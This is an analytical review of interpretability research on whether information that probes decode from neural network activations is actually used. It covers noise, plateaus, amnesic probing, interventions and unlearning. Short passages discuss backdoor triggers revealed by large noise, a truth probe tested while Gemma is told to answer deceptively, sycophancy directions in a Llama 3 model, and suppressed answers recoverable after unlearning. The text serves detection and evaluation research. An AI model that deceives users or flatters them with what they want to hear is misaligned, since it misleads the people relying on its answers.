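Noise tolerance also depends on the type of noise, so a layer that tolerates one type may not tolerate another. Borras and colleagues multiplied activations by random numbers instead of adding them. In some layers of networks with batch normalisation, noise with a standard deviation of 10 billion reduced accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. The activations had split into two groups, one near zero and one far from it. Multiplying zero by a random number gives zero, so the network could still transmit information through whether a value was near zero.

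Ren and colleagues checked whether escape noise, their measure of how much noise it takes to change a network's original answer, merely reflects confidence. During training, the networks' average confidence rose steadily while escape noise barely changed. The two can change separately because doubling every logit makes a network more confident but leaves its top answer the same at every noise level.

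They also tested whether noise reveals how a network organises its classes. They removed all the images of one class from the training data and gave its label to a random half of the images in another class, so that both labels fitted the same kind of image equally well. As they increased the noise in the activations, predictions for those images shifted steadily towards the reassigned label. Noise in the pixels or the weights didn't produce this shift. One possible reason is that noise added directly to an activation can move it in any direction, including directions that no change to the pixels could produce.

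Very large noise instead makes the output stop depending on the input. Ren and colleagues prove that, as noise grows, the input's contribution stays bounded while the noise's contribution keeps increasing. Eventually, only the network's fixed tendency to favour some classes remains. In networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network choose a target class, the great majority of runs under large noise gave the target class even without the trigger. The result held for five kinds of backdoor and three network architectures, but it was weaker in vision transformers, where the predictions spread out again at higher noise. This effect could help detect backdoors, but it can't show which information the network uses about a particular picture, because the output no longer depends on the picture at that noise level.

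To connect the output to a particular property, we need to control the direction of the displacement.

### Plateaus and sensitive directions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) measured how far they could move an activation before GPT-2 small's output changed. They took the last token's activation near the start of the network and rotated it towards random targets without changing its length. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial random activation instead, the output began to change immediately.

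They call the flat region around a real activation a plateau, and suggest that the network corrects small errors. They also acknowledge that GPT-2 may simply behave oddly when its activations are unlike those it normally produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) later found that even artificial activations designed to resemble real ones lacked these plateaus.

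Larger models also have stable regions, where changing an activation hardly changes the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gradually replaced the last token's activation in one prompt with that from another. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Models with random weights showed no such jumps. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. The researchers report similar results for several other model families, though not for Gemma.

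Plateaus limit what we can learn from $g$. Suppose the output is $\tanh(5h_1)$, which is nearly flat except around zero, and $h_1 = \pm1$ encodes the concept. At $h_1 = 1$ the gradient is only about 0.0009, so the first-order formula predicts that flipping the concept will change the output by about 0.002, when the actual change is about 2. A tiny gradient is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a property, and a gradient that shrinks during training may mean only that the activation has moved further into a plateau.

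*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traces the plateaus to the MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each additional layer between the displacement and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The MLPs' own gradients were small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the edges.

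The direction in which an activation is moved matters as well as the distance. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random one, which suggested that the model is most sensitive to meaningful directions. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this comparison was flawed because moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original, and that subtraction alone has a large effect. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, real and random activations gave almost the same result, as long as the random ones varied in the same way as real ones. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its finding.

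Of the displacements that Lee and Heimersheim compared, noise of equal strength in every direction changed GPT-2's output least. Such noise had already misled researchers by making the errors of sparse autoencoders seem unusually harmful. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation using a few directions, and replacing activations with these approximations changed the output far more than equally large noise of this kind did. Most of the difference disappeared when the random displacements varied as real activations do, although the result depended on the layer. Ren and colleagues' equal-strength noise may likewise understate how sensitive a network is to the changes its activations normally undergo.

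The answer can also depend on which output the researcher measures. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changing the direction of activations with changing their length in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Changes in direction did up to 42.9 times as much damage to next-token prediction, but changes in length did more damage to subject–verb agreement, so a single noise level can't describe both results. The pattern was different in other architectures.

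Some recent work comes closer to testing the directions that probes find. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) takes the difference between average activations for two groups of text, such as English and Mandarin or Python and Haskell, which is also a simple choice of probe weights. Moving activations along this direction produced a much stronger response in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B than moving them along random or sparse autoencoder directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that these difference directions had a stronger effect than mixtures of them across six models, including for properties such as sentiment and verb tense.

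So directions that separate two kinds of text can matter a great deal to the model, and the toy examples don't show that $w$ and $g$ are usually unrelated. But a language model can hardly predict the next word without distinguishing English from Mandarin, whereas it may often be able to do so without distinguishing "betrayed" from "greeted" on moral grounds. A strong response along a direction also doesn't show that the probe's critical noise predicts how strong the response is. To test that, researchers would have to measure both across many properties or many fine-tuned models and check whether they correlate.

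## What happens when probed information is removed or altered inside a model?

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took six linguistic properties that a linear probe can read from BERT's activations, removed them one at a time, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Removing the properties that the probe read most accurately did not do the most damage, so probing accuracy was not a guide to how much BERT used each property.

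### Removing a property from BERT

Subtracting a single probe direction can leave traces of the property behind, so Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier, projected the activations so that this classifier could no longer separate the labels, and trained another on the result. They repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

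In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were correct 94 per cent of the time before any removal. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property | Probing accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
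| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Some of the damage is easy to interpret. Without part-of-speech information, BERT filled in hidden words with "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a". Its accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, although probes could identify the boundaries with accuracy well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing.

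Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and importance had a magnitude of only about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probing accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information later.

The correlation is weak evidence for this. With six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The properties also fall in exactly the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, from 738 for grammatical relations down to 22 for phrase ends. If we instead measure importance by the gap between targeted and random removal, the rank correlation rises to 0.58, which is still not significant but is hardly evidence that the two are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the removals differ so much in size.

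Their comparison of layers is more convincing. Probes could read the 12 parts of speech with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with random removal. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe was nearly perfect at every layer, while the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. High probe accuracy was easy to achieve there, though, because the two tasks the probe distinguished used different vocabulary.

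### Collateral damage

A BERT activation has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little of it, even if some of those directions overlap. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. Using INLP to remove the 45 parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy to 14.6 per cent, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 4.9 per cent. By the original study's rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference from the original result to the random initialisation of INLP's classifiers, which made their run remove many more directions.

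Two further methods removed fewer directions, only 45 for the 45 parts of speech. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, running from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. LEACE calculates a removal that provably leaves nothing for a linear classifier to use. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65 per cent with mean projection and 71 per cent with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions left it at about 94 per cent. BERT's last layer does seem to rely on part of speech, but removing that information lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, not the 82 reported in the original experiment.

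Removing part of speech cleanly might also remove information that merely correlates with it. To check this, both studies restored the correct labels and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent after mean projection and 92 per cent after INLP. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to intact activations raises accuracy by 3 or 4 points, so these figures should be compared with 97 or 98 per cent rather than the original 94. Mean projection still seems to have removed little besides part of speech. The evidence comes from single runs on one model, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data to retest phrase boundaries.

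### When removal has no effect

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, exposed a different weakness in the phrase-boundary result by using a task whose structure they knew. Their models judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. The right answer depends on only two features, how the phrases are related (as "apple" is to "fruit") and whether the context reverses the inference. For example, "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I ate no fruit" implies "I ate no apple".

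A version of the language model RoBERTa was right on 79.8 per cent of these pairs. Removing either feature or both with INLP changed its accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Rozanova and colleagues then removed information about the correct answer. Probing accuracy for the answer fell from 78 to 41 per cent, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

The model's final classifier receives only the altered activation. If it still gives the right answer 78 per cent of the time, the activation must still contain the answer, regardless of the probe results. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activation holds many redundant copies, and that INLP removes too few directions when a property has only two or three labels. Another RoBERTa model, however, lost 16.5 points when they removed the answer. Phrase boundaries in BERT also have two labels each, and INLP removed few directions for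 them. BERT may not use phrase boundaries at that point, or it may have used copies that survived.

Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing, by deleting everything *except* the directions that the probes found. Accuracy rose quickly as they kept more of the directions for the correct answer or for the relation between the phrases. Keeping directions for the context did not clearly beat keeping randomly chosen ones. This method tests whether a few directions are enough for the model, so redundancy can't hide an effect. But it needs many random comparisons, because as few as three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full activation.

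When researchers remove a property from an earlier layer, later layers can restore it. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Linear removal leaves non-linear traces, and later layers can make those linearly decodable again. Networks can also compensate for a disabled component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another to make up for it, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads, though the repair was noisy and incomplete. Neither process can explain the null results for phrase boundaries or for RoBERTa, because in those tests only the final prediction step came after the removal.

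The effect of removing information also depends on where the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could decode each position's nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the directions those probes used had almost no effect, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random link.

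The model probably uses depth and distance in a step that the main removal didn't disrupt, which would explain why they look unused on this evidence. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys that determine where attention goes, and found that depth and distance contribute to them.

### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can check an intervention before they interpret its effect. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) train separate "validation probes" on fresh data and apply them to the altered activations. *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changed other properties.

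For the removal of a property with $k$ possible values, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, U),$$

where $\hat P$ is the set of probabilities that the validation probe gives after the removal, and $U$ gives every value the same probability. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For another property that should have stayed the same, selectivity is

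$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m},$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible. Their harmonic mean, $2cs/(c+s)$, is the intervention's *reliability*. Doing nothing gives perfect selectivity but little completeness, so it scores badly.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on choosing a verb for sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They targeted the subject's number ("boy") and checked whether the nearer noun's number ("keys") stayed the same. At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave, on average, about 83 per cent probability to either singular or plural, instead of the intended 50 per cent for each.

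The AlterRep method uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activation across their boundaries, so that "singular" becomes "plural". It scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues give a good reason for the difference. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but every English subject has number, so an activation with its number erased corresponds to no input. Some of INLP's low score may therefore come from testing a validation probe on activations unlike any it was trained on, rather than from information that INLP failed to remove.

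These criteria account for collateral damage only to the properties the researcher chooses to test, and here there was just one. They also rely on probes to show that the information is gone, but Rozanova and colleagues' models could still use information that probes could no longer detect. No method did well at every layer. AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three layers, and non-linear methods were better in earlier ones. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, so they are practical for models larger than BERT.

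### Swapping activations in a model that counts

Researchers can also replace an activation with one from a second input instead of erasing it. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black shapes in an image. The model has one activation for each patch of the image, plus a summary token that gathers information for the final answer.

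Huang and Chang took an image with a single square and replaced the activation of the square's patch with that of the visually identical patch from an image that also contained a second shape. In the middle layers, this swap changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1, even though probes read the total count poorly from these patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from them with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping them had no effect. By the middle layers, probes could read the count with similar accuracy from the summary token, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers.

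The inert patches in the final layers do hold readable information that the model doesn't use. This is easy to explain, because the classifier in a standard vision transformer takes only the summary token as input, so the patches can't affect the answer after the last attention step. The effect of swapping the summary token in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because later layers keep adding information from the patches to it. That information could outweigh the swapped value even if the model normally uses what the token already holds. Swapping the token and the patches together would help to settle whether it does.

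A rough signal such as "more than one shape" may explain why the poorly readable patches still changed the answer. That signal would be enough to move the answer from 1 to 2, which was all the swap had to do, whereas the probe had to name the exact count from 1 to 10. Results for images with more shapes fit this reading, because swaps moved the answer in the right direction but often missed the correct total. For example, when Huang and Chang moved a patch from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose to 2 and never to 3. They confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of images, all with one model.

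### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

Removing a whole probe direction can't show which parts of it matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* breaks down a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The autoencoder has 16,384 fixed directions $d_i$, called features. On a given input, feature $i$ fires with strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features. The probe's score is roughly the sum of $f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$, so the probe gives a lot of weight to features with a large $w^\top d_i$.

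The researchers told Gemma to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists, although that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

The next experiment deleted features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation and letting the model continue. Deleting 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 per cent. Deleting features that only the probe favoured changed 6 per cent of the answers, and deleting random features changed 1 per cent. But deleting the features favoured only by the probe moved the probe's own score by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared features.

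A deletion could also change answers by damaging the model's output in general, so the paper checks whether each response is still either "True" or "False", and all of them were. This check is weak, because a model that answered "False" to everything would pass. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". The paper argues that removing evidence of truth should have this effect, but any constant bias towards "False" would have it too.

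Other controls are stronger. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 14 per cent of the activation's length and the 16 shared features only 6 per cent, so the shared features' larger effect doesn't come from a larger deletion. The shared features also had the larger effect across five random seeds. However, the gap was much smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Deleting the shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe-aligned features.

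Removing the whole probe direction changed 18 per cent of the answers. Ranking features by the output's sensitivity alone was no better than ranking them by alignment, since the top 16 changed only 5 per cent. The paper suggests that the shared features affect the answers because they are both aligned with the probe and active, but neither ranking accounts for how strongly a feature fires. Sixteen features selected by combining alignment with activity changed 17.6 per cent of answers. In this model, the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to the causal features, but they are useful when combined with activity. The experiments cover one layer and one autoencoder, whose approximation leaves out part of each activation.

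### Detecting, steering and necessity

Researchers who build probes for safety often test whether a direction in a model's activations detects a behaviour, and whether steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction, makes the behaviour more or less common. A direction can pass both tests without being necessary for the behaviour.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when $h_1 + h_2$ is positive, and both numbers are $+1$ when a concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent. A probe that reads only $h_1$ detects the concept with perfect accuracy. Subtracting 3 from $h_1$ turns a "yes" into a "no", because $-2 + 1 = -1$. But setting $h_1$ to zero changes no answers, because $h_2$ still determines them.

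This pattern also appeared in 2026 tests of a Llama 3 model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two directions from the same layer could each be used to detect and steer sycophancy. One came from logistic regression and the other from the difference between the average activations of sycophantic and other responses. Projecting out the difference of averages made the model less sycophantic, while projecting out the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect. A null result for one direction is therefore weak evidence about the layer as a whole. Deleting a direction may also fail to suppress a behaviour that the direction can detect and steer, so the deletion itself needs testing.

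### Activations that the model never produces

Projecting out a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If that component is usually around 9 for true statements and 7 for false ones, setting it to zero moves every activation far past the usual value for false statements. This strong push towards "false" may be mistaken for a loss of information about truth. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacing a value with zero and replacing it with the average as different doses of one intervention, some of them well outside the model's normal range.

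Replacing part of an activation with values from other real activations doesn't guarantee a realistic result either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. In real models, they found that swaps along a difference of averages, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and swaps along a learned direction all produced activations unlike natural ones.

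Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it triggers a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger, because the intervention can then give the expected answer by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes of this kind in four language models so they knew which interventions depended on them. Measuring how far an altered activation lay from its natural neighbours didn't help identify those interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than guessing in every model.

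Liu and Chen's test holds later neurons within the range seen on natural inputs with the same answer, and checks how much of the model's decision remains. It worked well when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, no more than 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of intervention on verb agreement. This intervention was a trained search that Liu and Chen had barred from the main directions of variation.

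These results are fairly reassuring about simple swaps like the ones in the counting experiment, though Liu and Chen tested only language models. They are less informative about deletions, which were not tested. The coherence check on the truth probe covers only the final answer, so it can't rule out that some answers changed by a route the model doesn't normally use.

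## Does fine-tuning change a model's use of information before it removes the information?

Fine-tuning can stop a model from producing something long before its activations stop representing it. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained on an artificial language, where researchers know every rule and can check which ones a model follows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed half the rules from the training data and tracked the models' output and activations. The models soon stopped using the missing rules to write but kept using them to read, so whether a model "uses" information depends on the task.

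### A language with deleted rules

A sentence in this language starts as a single hidden symbol, one of 24. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after four rounds there are 16. The model sees only these 16, as tokens. Each symbol can become any of six pairs, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so we can recover every choice from the tokens. With 24 starting symbols and 15 choices per sentence, there are about 11 trillion valid sentences.

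Luo and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. Only one in 32,768 of the original sentences does this. Fine-tuning updated all the weights, with no penalty for using deleted rules and no new rules to learn.

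The models wrote 8,192 sentences at each checkpoint, and the measure of behaviour was the share of choices that used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, about half did.

To measure representation, they took a sentence $x$ written with kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, giving $x'$. They then compared the final-layer activations from which the model predicts the last token:

$$q = \frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\bigr].$$

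Here $d$ is the number of entries in the activation, and $\hat h$ is the activation after each entry is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A $q$ close to 1 means the model represents the deleted pair and its synonym almost identically. The comparison case replaces the hidden symbol with a different one, which shows how low $q$ falls when the meaning changes.

They also trained a fresh linear probe at each checkpoint to identify the hidden symbol. They trained the probe only on kept rules and tested it on sentences that used a deleted rule at that symbol. It could therefore succeed only if the model represented the deleted pairs in the same way as their synonyms.

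Luo and colleagues did not probe a model that had never seen the deleted rules, but this matters less here than usual. They assigned pairs to symbols at random, so a model that hasn't learned the rule can't infer the symbol from the pair itself. Earlier tokens narrow down the options for some symbols, so such a model might do better than 1 in 24, but it could hardly match the near-perfect accuracy that the fine-tuned models maintained for most of the experiment.

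### A fast change and a slow one

The share of deleted rules in the models' sentences fell from one half to almost zero at all four levels. The value of $q$ stayed near 1 during this drop and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Probe accuracy also fell late.

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, $\eta$, which suggests that they have different causes. Since Adam changes each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step, a weight moves a distance $\eta t$ in $t$ steps if they all go in the same direction, but typically only $\eta\sqrt t$ if the direction varies at random. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance $D$ is therefore

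$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2 .$$

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change happen three times sooner and a noise-driven change nine times sooner. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The curves for writing coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, while those for $q$ and the probe coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. It therefore seems that a steady gradient suppresses the deleted rules, while accumulating random changes to the weights gradually degrade their representations.

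The ratio between the two times is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$. With a learning rate ten times higher, the slow change would still come later, but the ratio would be only a tenth as large, so there is no general answer to how long a representation outlasts a behaviour.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues excluded any wrong token from the loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest, a gap that makes the token about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. The models then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but $q$ and probe accuracy declined on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the representations to erode.

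Ordinary training settings also affected whether and when probe accuracy fell. A strong enough pull towards the original weights kept it near 100 per cent for the whole run, while strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made it fall sooner. Neither setting changed how quickly the models stopped writing with deleted rules.

The fast change took longer for rules at higher levels of the tree. Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first gradient step, which depends on how much the restriction changes the probabilities of the next token. If $m$ is the original number of pairs per symbol, $k$ the number kept and $v$ the number of symbols, the typical change for level $\ell$ is

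$$\delta_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac1v\left(\frac1{k^\ell}-\frac1{m^\ell}\right)} .$$

At the lowest level, for example, about six tokens could originally follow the first token of a pair, each with probability 1/6. After the restriction, about three can, each with probability 1/3. At higher levels, more random choices lie between the rule and the token, so the restriction changes the token probabilities less. When $k$ is much smaller than $m$, the change shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\ell/2}$, so the time to suppress a rule should grow as $k^{\ell/2}$. With three kept pairs, a rule at the top level should take about five times as long to suppress as one at the bottom, and the measured curves fit this scaling.

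The derivation assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed and only the final readout changes, as in the toy model, where one output weight goes to zero and disconnects a feature from the output. Luo and colleagues also trained a linear approximation of the network, in which the features cannot adapt. It matched the real network at the lowest level but was slower at higher levels, so the real models' internal features must also have changed during the fast phase, in ways that $q$ did not detect.

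### Writing and reading

A deleted rule can still help a model predict text, even if the model never uses that rule to generate text. Suppose that "k p" and "r t" both stand for the symbol A, and the fine-tuning data leaves out "r t". If "r t" later appears in a sentence, the model can still predict what follows better by treating the pair as an A.

Luo and colleagues tested this with sentences in which the last token and every choice leading directly to it followed kept rules, and all other choices followed deleted rules. To predict the last token well, the models had to interpret the deleted rules in the context. Their loss stayed close to the best achievable value long after they had stopped generating text with those rules, and rose only when $q$ began to fall. On sentences written entirely with deleted rules, their loss rose early.

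The same thing happened when the models continued a sentence. Luo and colleagues gave them a first half in which each choice had a 50% chance of using a deleted rule. The models wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules, and most of the time the two halves fit together, which requires a model to infer which symbol the first half stands for. Much later in fine-tuning, halves that didn't fit together became common, but only when the first half contained deleted rules.

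The models stopped using the information to write, but their use of it for reading declined at about the same time as their representation of it, so they didn't simply stop using information they still represented. The timing agrees partly because only the decoder comes after the activation that $q$ compares, so nearly identical activations must give nearly identical predictions. The linear probe provides more independent evidence because it decodes the hidden symbol at an earlier token.

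The information may have remained even after the probe eventually failed. The tokens still determine the symbol, and a probe trained on deleted pairs might have recovered it. The models lost a shared representation that let the rest of the network process "r t" like "k p".

Luo and colleagues also resumed training on the full language from different checkpoints, using a single seed. From checkpoints between the fast and slow changes, the models relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. However, relearning began to slow at checkpoints where probe accuracy was still close to 100 per cent. Fine-tuning was still making the deleted rules less probable at that stage, and relearning had to undo this. The speed of relearning therefore depends on how strongly the rules were suppressed as well as on the state of the representation.

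### French after English-only training

The result carries over to natural language, at least in a small model. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched randomly between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it only on English. The model had almost stopped writing French well before step 100. To track its representations, they compared its activations for each French sentence and for the same sentence with its middle words shuffled. These activations became much more similar only after step 100, which suggests the model was becoming less sensitive to the sentence's structure.

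Another test compared how much relevant and unrelated contexts helped the model predict a sentence. Before the representations changed, relevant French context was about as useful as relevant English context. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped almost as little as it did for a model trained only on English. In a separate test, the fine-tuned model relearned French almost immediately from step 100, but from step 1,000 it needed nearly as much training as the English-only model.

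Many studies of forgetting lack a control like that English-only model. But Luo and colleagues did not use it for the shuffled-sentence measure, so we don't know what similarity to expect from a model without French. The fast and slow changes are also less separated here, with representations changing after about 100 of the 100,000 steps.

English and Turkish, which share much less structure, gave similar results. The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code in a single formatting style, and found the separation only in some cases.

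### Answers that a new decoder can recover

A surviving representation matters more in unlearning, because unlearning methods deliberately suppress outputs. The insensitive-decoder theorem showed that a model could keep an answer in its activations without outputting it. To test whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of several unlearned language models. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's own and learned to produce the suppressed answers from that layer's activations. They trained it on 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

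The correct answer to one question, about the year a party took place in a news story, was 2005. After unlearning by three methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but new decoders at layer 28 of all three produced 2005. Across questions about invented authors, news and hazardous biology, the decoders generally recovered more information than the models' own outputs revealed.

Testing on new questions rules out memorisation of the training answers, but the decoder could still have learned related facts from those answers. For Llama-2-7B, a decoder has about 131 million weights, far more than it needs to store the answers to 80 questions. The invented-author benchmark has 400 questions about 20 authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting it by question rather than by author, so a typical author would have about 16 questions in the training set and 4 in the test set. If a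 training answer gives an author's home country, the decoder may be able to predict the language of their first novel.

Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to train the same decoder on a model that never learned about those authors. They include the model from before unlearning, which gives an upper bound on how much a decoder might recover but no lower bound.

A floor matters even more for the news articles, where the model continues an article from its opening and is scored from 0 to 100 on word overlap with the real continuation. Three unlearning methods reduced the score from 56.3 to 0.3 or less. Almost any fluent continuation would share some common words and names with the original, so scores this low suggest that the models had stopped writing ordinary news prose. A new decoder could raise the score just by restoring fluency, without recovering a memorised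 sentence.

After unlearning, the model's output still revealed a lot about the invented authors, although its hidden layers may contain more. The share of answers that implied the correct one fell from 26.7 per cent to between 15.6 and 18.6 per cent with the three methods for which Reisizadeh and colleagues probed the model's layers. When they sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score was 84.3 before unlearning and between 75.9 and 96.7 afterwards.

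Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the suppression mainly to the decoder becoming insensitive to the relevant directions. They infer this from the gap between hidden layers and output, without measuring how much a step in those directions changes the logits. The party question shows why that measurement is necessary, because the layers of Llama-2-7B after layer 28 could have changed the activation before it reached the model's own decoder. Researchers could check by attaching the original model's decoder to the unlearned model's final activations. If this restored the answers, changes to the decoder would explain the suppression; otherwise, the cause would more likely lie in the earlier layers.

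Removing recoverable information may make relearning harder in some cases. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a training method, PARS, that makes the answers harder for such decoders to recover. After 75 steps of retraining on a few of the news texts, overlap with the articles returned to 26.8 with PARS, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. That is 35 per cent lower, although they claim a reduction of 61 per cent in their introduction. PARS didn't help with the invented authors, where it and the standard method it builds on both ended at 20.4.

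### Could a linear probe miss the answer?

Linear probes appear to have missed information on the biology questions. RMU, an unlearning method that pushes hidden activations away from their usual values, had looked successful when earlier researchers applied linear probes to multiple-choice questions. But the new decoders recovered substantial content from the model's hidden layers after RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that standard linear probes can miss information that remains in a model.

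That may be true, but their comparison doesn't show that the missing information was non-linear. The new decoder is itself a single matrix, so each of its scores is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It differs more importantly from a multiple-choice probe in that it writes a whole answer instead of making one decision from one activation. Each word goes back through the model's layers, which can use it to help produce the next.

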